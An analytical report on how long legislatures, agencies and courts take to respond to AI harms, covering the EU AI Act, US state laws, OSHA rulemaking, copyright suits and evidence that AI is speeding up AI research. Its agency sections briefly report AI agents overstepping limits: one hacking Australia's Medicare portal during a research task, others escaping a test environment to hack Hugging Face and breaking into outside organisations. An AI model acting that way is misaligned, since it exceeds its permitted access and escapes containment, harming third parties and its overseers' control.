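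Counting from the proposal also leaves out the time between the first signs of a problem and the proposal itself. The duties on recruitment software are an example. In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's applications. The Commission's white paper on AI named recruitment as a high-risk use in February 2020. If the Reuters report counts as the first sign, recognition took 16 months, the decision 53 and implementation 40, for a total of 109 months, or just over nine years. That total ends on the day the duties start, and they may take longer to change how companies hire. The starting point is debatable, since researchers had warned about biased software before 2018, but an earlier one would make the total longer.

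Lawmakers responded faster to general-purpose models, partly because slow negotiations happened to leave the Act unfinished when these models took off. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for, and the model behind a chatbot has no single use. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, explain that such models did not fit the draft's risk levels, so lawmakers had to add provisions for them midway through the negotiations. The resulting duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Reuel and Undheim think that if these models had taken off after the Act passed, it might have been largely useless against them.

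Reuel and Undheim complain that policymakers often write a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years. The EU reopened its AI Act much sooner. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The Annex III duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027 and the Annex I duties from August 2027 to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com. The amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps.

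The main practical reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. A system that meets an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the others were still unfinished. Without standards, a company selling exam-scoring software would have had to work out how accurate the law required the software to be.

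The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the Omnibus should have fixed them. People who want the protections object to the postponement itself, because job applicants will wait another 16 months for them.

The Omnibus itself passed quickly. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This was about eight months after the proposal and six days before the Annex III duties were originally due to start. Disagreement over Annex I had delayed a deal that observers expected in April, but according to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the August date put lawmakers under pressure to finish.

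Changing dates is much easier than designing a new system of rules, so the comparison with the original Act is not a fair one. Still, the EU can clearly legislate in less than half the usual time when its institutions broadly agree and face a firm deadline. Much of the original 39 months must therefore have gone into deciding what the rules should be and getting governments and parties to accept them.

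### Congress and the American states

By early December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had not passed a general law on AI. It had passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow.

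The most ambitious bipartisan attempt at a federal AI law came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and NPR reported that the leaders of both parties showed little interest in it.

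In September 2026, after a series of grim warnings from within the industry, members of Congress from both parties talked about AI with more urgency, but most of them left Washington until after the November elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Democrats had less reason to compromise because they expected to win at least one chamber. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes that they are now set to control both from January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will have to start again, and a Republican president could still veto it.

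Several states have moved much faster. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a first attempt to regulate the most advanced models. Its sponsor introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 took about nine months to pass and another three to take effect. Including the failed attempt, the process took less than two years.

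New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, took about nine months to become law. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that set its start for January 2027, about a year later.

Colorado decided fastest but then delayed its law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers decisions about jobs, loans and housing, much like the EU's Annex III. Legislators introduced the bill in April 2024, and the governor signed it five weeks later. The duties were due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved them to the end of June 2026, which put at least 25 months between signing and implementation. Passing a law before people have settled how it will work may only postpone their disagreements.

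Congress could also stop California and New York from applying their laws by freezing state laws about AI development, even if it put little in their place. Cochrane fears this outcome. Supporters of a single federal standard answer that companies cannot work under 50 sets of rules. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told NPR that a few states were already setting a muddled national standard by default.

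### Slowness and disagreement

California, New York and Colorado passed AI laws within months, even though their bills had to get through committees and two chambers, faced lobbyists, and could be vetoed by the governor. The number of steps therefore cannot be the main reason that Congress has not done the same. A more likely reason is that Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, whereas Congress has no majority for any particular approach.

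Members of Congress disagree about whether and how to regulate AI. In September 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could slow down voluntarily and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action. The disagreement does not exactly follow party lines, since Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both want restrictions. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) also reports little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

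A legislature that has considered a law and decided against it has not been slow. People who agree with Johnson think Congress has been right for four years to decide against one. Counting those years as decision delay requires first showing that a law was needed. The pacing problem concerns only speed, so it can't be used to show this.

Congress can be slow to pass a bill because it lacks time or because it lacks a majority. If a majority already supports the bill, a few more weeks in session might be enough to pass it, and more staff and simpler procedures also help. In September 2026 no such majority existed, so cancelling the election break would probably have changed little. That kind of delay lasts until enough members are persuaded or voters replace enough of them.

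People suffering from a slow harm may not care which kind of delay they face, since the harm keeps building up either way. Slow recognition also contributes to later political disagreement, because legislators who cannot tell whether AI is reducing junior hiring have less reason to agree on a law about it.

### Problems that existing law can handle

Counting the years until an AI statute takes effect makes sense only if the problem needs a new statute. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, describes four kinds of legal problem that often follow technological change:

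1. People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage something newly possible.
2. It may be unclear how existing law applies to it.
3. Existing law may cover things it should leave alone, or miss things it should cover.
4. Existing law may rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

Laws written specially for a new technology usually have to come from a legislature, but courts can often clear up uncertainty about how existing law applies to it. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee disagreed about what should happen to their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and decided the case like a custody dispute. The state's supreme court held that they were neither persons nor property, and settled the case without new legislation by weighing the two parents' interests. Bennett Moses also recalls a justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case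 about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. General law should have been enough to decide it, as it is for most new devices.

When existing law covers the wrong things, courts can help only up to a point. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and clean. The rule would keep out a silent, harmless car but might not cover a noisy one that flew over the park. US law had a real gap of this kind on genetic discrimination. It protected workers with a disability, but probably not healthy workers whose genes put them at risk of one. In 1995 the federal agency responsible for equality at work tried to read the law more broadly, but the Supreme Court later took a view that implicitly ruled out that reading. That left Congress to fill the gap, which it did in 2008.

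In the recruitment example, EU law already prohibited sex discrimination in hiring in 2018, whether a manager or a program did the sorting, so applicants have some legal protection during the nine years before the AI Act's duties apply. The new duties matter because the old prohibition is hard to use against software, since rejected applicants have little chance of discovering that they have a claim. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and so hard to tell whether it treated an applicant unfairly.

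Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, argues that the idea of a pacing problem rests on the mistaken assumption that technology develops by itself, changes society and then forces the law to adjust. If this were true, the same invention should lead to similar legal changes everywhere. Jones compares several technologies across countries and finds no such pattern.

The OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, illustrates Jones's point. The United States granted a patent on it and went on to grant hundreds of patents on other animals. Canada refused the patent, and its Supreme Court ruled out patents on higher animals, even though the two countries' patent laws were worded almost identically. Americans had come to see the mouse as one more invention, while Canadians saw it as something new.

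AI provides similar evidence. ChatGPT reached Europe and the United States at about the same time, but the EU responded with a chapter of binding rules on general-purpose models, while Congress passed nothing comparable and California and New York wrote their own laws. The technology cannot explain these differences, so Jones is right that a new invention does not determine which law a country needs, or whether it needs one.

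The objection is much weaker against the idea of response time. One can measure how long a government takes to act on a harm without believing that technology drives history. Jones accepts that it is still reasonable to start from a technology, identify a social problem and ask what legal change would help. But the objection does mean that a year without a new statute is not always evidence that the law has fallen behind.

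### Harms that existing law misses

Bennett Moses deliberately limits the four kinds of problem to technologies whose mere existence creates a need for legal change. A slightly cheaper way of making something rarely needs a legal response. Many such improvements together may change the economy enough to lead to tax or labour reforms, but Bennett Moses excludes these cumulative effects. Most slow-onset harms belong to this excluded group. Existing law can classify everything the accountants' software does, and each firm that stops hiring juniors is acting legally. The finding that old law usually copes with new technology is therefore weak evidence about slow-onset harms.

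Liu agrees that existing rules already cover important parts of what AI does, and compares several of them to find the gaps. Safety standards cover physical accidents and the AI Act covers the risks of particular systems, but neither gives governments regular information on which tasks machines are taking over across the economy. Labour law and unemployment support mostly deal with jobs and firms, so they may offer nothing to workers whose tasks change while their job titles stay the same. Liu is writing about robots, but the reasoning applies equally well to office software.

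A government can sometimes respond to change driven by AI without new regulation. Legislatures usually pass a budget every year, and a budget can pay for training places without mentioning AI. If officials knew that experienced accountants would be in short supply, they might be able to fund trainees within a year or two. In that case, the long time it took to pass the AI Act is a poor guide to how fast they could act. Most of the delay would come before the decision, when nobody had noticed the problem or had the job of looking for it.

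The AI Act would not fill this gap either, even once all of it applies in August 2028. From December 2027, an accounting firm that uses AI to choose between junior applicants will have duties under the Act, but a firm will have none for using AI so that it no longer needs juniors.

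## How long agencies and courts take to apply the law

Agencies and courts can often respond to AI under existing authority, without waiting years for a new statute, but their own procedures are slow. In the United States, major workplace safety rules have taken almost eight years on average, and one copyright case about AI took more than six years to reach a ruling on appeal.

### How a US agency makes a rule

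Congress often sets a broad goal in a statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules, which bind companies just as the statute does. Most major rules go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment, considers the comments and publishes a final rule. People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down, arguing, for example, that the agency acted arbitrarily.

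Much of the work on a new rule comes before the agency proposes it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards. OSHA has to show that a new standard is technically possible and affordable in every industry it would cover. Its staff visit workplaces to collect evidence, but generally only where the employer agrees. Designing a survey of an industry and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. OSHA may also have to consult a panel of small businesses and send its scientific analysis out for peer review. After proposing the standard, it normally holds public hearings, where a judge may let participants cross-examine witnesses.

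GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took seven years and nine months on average, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years. About four and a half years of that average came before OSHA proposed the standard, and just over three came after. GAO started counting when OSHA first announced that it was working on a standard, so the average excludes the time it took to notice the hazard, as well as any time employers had to comply once the standard was finished. OSHA's average decision delay alone was almost as long as the whole eight-year response of the hypothetical government in the first section.

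The true average is probably higher, because GAO could only time standards that OSHA had finished. OSHA began work on a standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, in 1997. The standard was still unfinished in 2012, and OSHA issued the final version in 2016.

OSHA issued the quickest of the 58 standards in 1989, 15 months after announcing the work. That single rule updated the exposure limits for more than 400 substances, and a federal court later threw out all of it because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance. Rulings like this make agencies reluctant to hurry, so OSHA spends some of the years it takes to develop a standard making sure that it will survive in court.

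Deadlines seem to speed up the work. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the standards, and OSHA finished these in an average of four years and seven months, about half the time it took for the others. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also excused OSHA from part of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine.

Auditors told a Senate hearing that the Transportation Department adopted safety rules in no more than half the time OSHA needed, and the Environmental Protection Agency in about two-thirds of it, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). OSHA can also act without a new rule, because employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards. It used this duty in 2009 against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death. But the duty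 covers only recognized hazards, so it is least useful for harms that build up unnoticed.

### Whether procedure has made rulemaking too slow

Many legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified". In their view, Congress, the White House and above all the courts have added so many requirements that agencies can no longer make necessary rules in a reasonable time, and sometimes don't try. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that agencies then leave outdated rules in place and turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open to public scrutiny.

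Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 final rules that the US Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department's work includes national parks, mining and endangered species. They compared rules proposed up to 1975 with those proposed from 1976 on, when the added requirements had supposedly taken hold.

In the later period, the department issued over 50% more rules a year and still completed almost nine in ten of the rules it proposed, but it took longer to finish them. Before 1976 it finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and 90% within a year. Afterwards it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

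Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that researchers who questioned ossification had tested the wrong claim, since nobody doubts that agencies can issue routine rules quickly. He argued that ossification affects the hundred or so rules each year that have major economic consequences and provoke serious disputes.

Pierce also objected that Yackee and Yackee started measuring too late. Courts may reject a final rule if the proposal did not adequately foreshadow it, so an agency has to do most of its work before it publishes anything. Pierce cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in which the stage before the proposal lasted four years on average and the stage after it one and a half years.

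Some of Yackee and Yackee's own data support Pierce. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, but virtually all of its other rules. Endangered species rules can be highly contentious because they may restrict how people use land.

Pierce goes too far in suggesting that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. This estimate assumes that the department divided its time between the stages before and after a proposal in the same proportions as the EPA did on toxic air pollution. Those proportions vary a great deal between agencies. The stage before the proposal was about 2.7 times as long as the stage after it in the EPA study, but only 1.4 times as long in GAO's averages for OSHA.

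The causes of delay are uncertain too. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise?* that the EPA generally finished its rules within one and a half to two years, and that the strictest procedures added little time. Johnson warns that the EPA might have looked quick because it avoided contentious rules. If so, the data would not include the worst effect of slow procedure, which is that some rules are never proposed.

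The two sides of this debate give fairly similar estimates of how long rulemaking takes now, which is what matters for response time, although much of the debate is about whether it has become slower and whose fault that is. A routine rule may take a year or two after it is proposed, while a contentious one can take many years from start to finish. A first rule on replacing workers with AI would almost certainly be contentious, so OSHA's average is a better guide to how long it would take than the Interior Department's.

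Agencies can work with much less procedure than this. Pierce describes a board that Congress set up in 1852 to make steamboats safer, at a time when their boilers often exploded. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it faced no other required procedure and no review by federal courts. Within five years it had cut explosions by 80%, while the modern road safety agency took almost twenty years on a rule about one well-known hazard. The drawback was that a boat owner whom the board treated unfairly could not take it to court. The board also dealt with a harm that was easy to recognize, because anyone could see an explosion.

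### The Medicare breach

An agency cannot act on a problem it does not know about, and with AI it may depend on a company to tell it. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files on the Medicare site. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

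Documents that a minister later gave to parliament show how long each step took. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

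The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. If officials had read the email and telephoned the prime minister immediately, they would have saved only nine days. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister was complaining about OpenAI's disclosure.

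The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. It was easier to recognize than a harm that develops slowly, because it happened on a single morning, it left a record that a company could search, and the company eventually reported it. A fall in junior hiring across thousands of accounting firms leaves no single record to search, and no firm has a reason to report it.

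### The European Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate companies and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Two sets of incidents gave it an early chance to use these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

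*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the European Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January.

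This is a quick start for an authority that gained its powers in August, but opening an investigation only begins the formal process. Liu's institutional lag would end when the investigation opened, while response time would continue until the companies changed how they contain their models. That could take years, judging by the Commission's first case under another recent law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

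The Commission may also lack the power it needs. The AI Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the companies contested a fine on this point, the EU's courts would have to decide what the exemption covers, which could add years.

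### Staff and technical standards

An agency with clear powers still needs enough staff to use them. OSHA usually assigns at least five people to each standard, and GAO heard that work on several standards suffered when the agency prioritized another. Yackee and Yackee found a similar pattern in the Interior Department, where the National Park Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs spent less and issued fewer rules after the mid-1970s, while two other agencies spent more and issued more. The changes in spending may not have caused the changes in rulemaking, because Congress's interest in each agency was changing too.

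AI can also add to an agency's workload. In *AI v. the Law*, Long counts the limited capacity of enforcement bodies as part of the pacing problem and expects AI tools to create more cases for them, such as those involving deceptive deepfakes. If fraudsters use AI to run ten times as many scams, an office with the same number of investigators can pursue a much smaller share of them.

Late technical standards can also delay an agency, as they did with the AI Act's high-risk duties. OSHA, by contrast, could draw on many safety standards that industry bodies had already written when it started work in the early 1970s. Congress told it to adopt them within two years without notice and comment. This gave OSHA a large rulebook almost at once, but each update had to go through the ordinary slow procedure. Four decades later, GAO found that the vast majority of those standards had never changed.

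### Why court rulings come late and bind few people

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that courts should have the main role in applying the law to new technology. General law already offers compensation for injuries, enforces contracts and punishes fraud, and judges adapt it one case at a time. The paper argues that special laws for AI are likely to come too early, when lawmakers are still guessing how the technology will develop, and may lock in early designs and protect large companies from competition.

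The same features make courts slow. A US federal judge can't take up a worrying trend until someone who has suffered a concrete injury, or is about to, brings a case. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. If the case survives, the two sides spend months or years on discovery, in which each obtains documents and testimony from the other. The judge may then decide the case on the written evidence or send it to trial, and the loser can appeal.

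Copyright disputes about AI show how long courts can take to apply the law. Most of these disputes depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) and Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026) report the latest steps described below.

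| Case | Filed | Latest step | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | May 2020 | An appeals court rejected Ross's fair use defence in September 2026 | 6 years and 4 months |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (the authors' suit) | August 2024 | The court gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | December 2023 | Still pending in November 2026 | Almost 3 years |

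Thomson Reuters sued Ross for copying case summaries from its legal database, Westlaw, to train a rival search tool. It filed the suit before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Ross shut down in January 2021, so the appeals court ruled on a product that had been off the market for more than five years. The appeal came before any trial.

The New York Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of using its articles without permission to build their models. In a long dispute over discovery, the newspaper sought a large number of ChatGPT conversations to see whether the chatbot reproduced its articles for users, and OpenAI argued that handing them over would invade users' privacy. In November 2025, almost two years after the newspaper sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI objected, and a second judge upheld the order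 in January 2026.

When a ruling comes, it may bind few people. A federal trial court's decision binds only the parties, although other judges may find it persuasive. An appeals court's decision also binds the lower federal courts in its region. The court that ruled on Ross covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. The court also distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, so six years of litigation did not settle the main question about chatbots. Two trial judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, but one of them added that such copying would often be illegal.

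Suits over harm to ChatGPT's users are at an earlier stage. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and aided or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

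These suits support part of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. Misleading customers about a product's safety was unlawful long before chatbots existed, so the states did not have to wait for Congress. But the first state sued three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If the cases move at the pace of the New York Times's suit, they may still be pending in 2029.

### How lawsuits change conduct before a judgment

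Measuring only the time to a final judgment makes courts look less effective than they are. Most lawsuits never reach one, but companies may still settle, or change what they do because they fear losing. Ross, for example, closed before any court had ruled on its copying, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

The authors' suit against Anthropic also had a large effect without an appeal. In June 2025 the judge held that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic could have owed enormous damages for the pirated books, and within three months it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Other AI companies could see how much they might have to pay for keeping such a library. However, the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training, so it left authors no more certain whether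 a company may train on books it buys legally.

Expected liability may also have made ChatGPT safer for children. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls about five weeks later, at the end of September, far sooner than any trial could have started. The lawsuit was not the only pressure on OpenAI, which also faced intense press coverage and an inquiry into chatbots that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had opened that month.

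Judges can also act early by issuing a preliminary injunction, which orders a defendant to stop doing something while the case continues. To get one, a claimant generally has to show that it will probably win and that without the order it will suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right later. Music publishers sought such an order to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics. In March 2025 a judge refused, partly because they had not shown irreparable harm. By then Anthropic had agreed to keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, so the publishers got some protection without the injunction.

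These examples weaken the second premise for disputes where a known company may owe a large sum to people who can prove their losses. A company has much less reason to change if it expects to win, or if damages would be small compared with what it earns in the meantime. AI companies kept training models on copyrighted text while the fair use cases continued, and some also bought licences from publishers.

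### Slow-onset harms in court

Courts have sometimes dealt with harms that took decades to appear. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. American states began suing tobacco companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. In November 1998, 46 states reached a joint settlement in which the companies agreed to make large payments and restrict their advertising. The suits came very late, but the states could at least point to diagnosed illnesses, medical bills and a small number of manufacturers.

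Probably no one could bring a case about the missing accountants. A graduate whom no firm hires has no contract with the firms, and the firms have broken no law. The graduate would also struggle to prove that AI was the cause, since even economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about how much interest rates contributed. Each firm could truthfully reply that its decision barely affected the profession.

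If audit firms train too few juniors, the people who lose most may be clients who get bad audits fifteen years later. They could sue their auditors, and the threat of lawsuits might persuade firms to check their AI systems more carefully. But awarding damages would not reverse the industry's earlier failure to train enough juniors. An injunction would not help much either, because in the early years nobody could show that irreparable harm was likely.

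An agency is better placed than a court because it can act before anyone is harmed, if its powers cover the problem. In the United States, state boards of accountancy already require supervised experience before they license an accountant, but they cannot make firms hire the juniors who need it.

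## Whether AI could make slow harms arrive sooner than a response

An eight-year response is quick enough for a harm that takes thirty years to become entrenched. The third premise is that AI shortens the thirty years by more than institutions can shorten the eight. Nobody has yet seen a slow harm driven by AI go from first sign to entrenchment, so the case for this premise rests on forecasts about technological progress and on evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research.

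### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that technological progress could soon become about ten times faster. The paper compares the supply of human researchers, which grows by about 4% a year, with AI research effort, meaning the number of human researchers needed to match all AI systems' contribution to research.

By one estimate, AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Growth this fast can go unnoticed at first. Suppose AI does the work of 1,000 researchers alongside ten million human researchers. A year later it does the work of 25,000, only a quarter of one percent of the human total. After three years it does the work of more than 15 million.

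MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner. In their conservative scenario, growth in AI research effort then slows from 25-fold to fivefold a year, which still multiplies it about ten million times over the following decade.

A century of progress in a decade would require much less than this. In their model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, because new ideas become harder to find and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. That allowance is an assumption, and their conclusion would be weaker if the allowance had to be much larger.

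They accept that drug trials and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, but reply that total progress depends on the average across fields, so a few very fast fields could make up for the slow ones. This is a reasonable answer about progress as a whole, but it does not help much with a particular harm. If a harm depends on accountants retiring, for example, even a hundred years of progress in mathematics would not make it arrive sooner.

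MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader.

If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would take the same course. But people cannot think or learn ten times faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this mismatch asymmetric acceleration. They compare it to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the normal time.

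The comparison shows why decisions would get worse, but it leaves out that many harms also depend on what people do. If everyone were awake for a tenth of the day, generals would plan invasions more slowly and firms would take longer to reorganise. Asymmetric acceleration therefore delays the human parts of a harm as well as the response to it.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence of acceleration so far comes from inside AI companies. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to a summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck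 to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. METR estimated that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

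Researchers' own estimates tend to be higher. Anthropic's researchers thought the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as a likely overestimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times and adds that overall progress would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

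The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show a similar difference between activity and progress. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' labour for every working day of human labour. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

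*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose experiments as well as human experts. Twenty-four experts and 20 AI models attempted eight open-ended problems in AI research, with at least two experts on each problem. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a single AI programmer ran all the experiments, so their coding skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

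Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the models and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so models were reaching good results much sooner. But the quality of their final results improved no faster than before, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout the period.

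The problems in TasteVal were also easier to work on than much real research, because they had clear scores and gave quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this drop could be due to chance. They found no truly new component in any of the 540 final submissions they examined from the models. This is weak evidence that AI lacks originality, because the human experts' submissions had none either.

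### From AI research to the rest of the economy

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up because most of the work happens on computers, the people who build the tools also use them, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. An AI company can try hundreds of training methods in a week. But an accounting firm that uses AI to check annual accounts has one main audit season a year to see how well the AI works, and some mistakes come to light only when a client goes bankrupt.

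The benchmarks that show acceleration also cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, but those three mostly concern programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. On the fourth, which showed no acceleration, models get only five attempts to produce working code and have no outside tools.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) acknowledges that progress may not depend on agents being good at open-ended work. AI research could therefore accelerate even if they remain poor at it. In that case, AI models could improve very quickly while firms continued to adopt them at the steady pace surveys have found so far.

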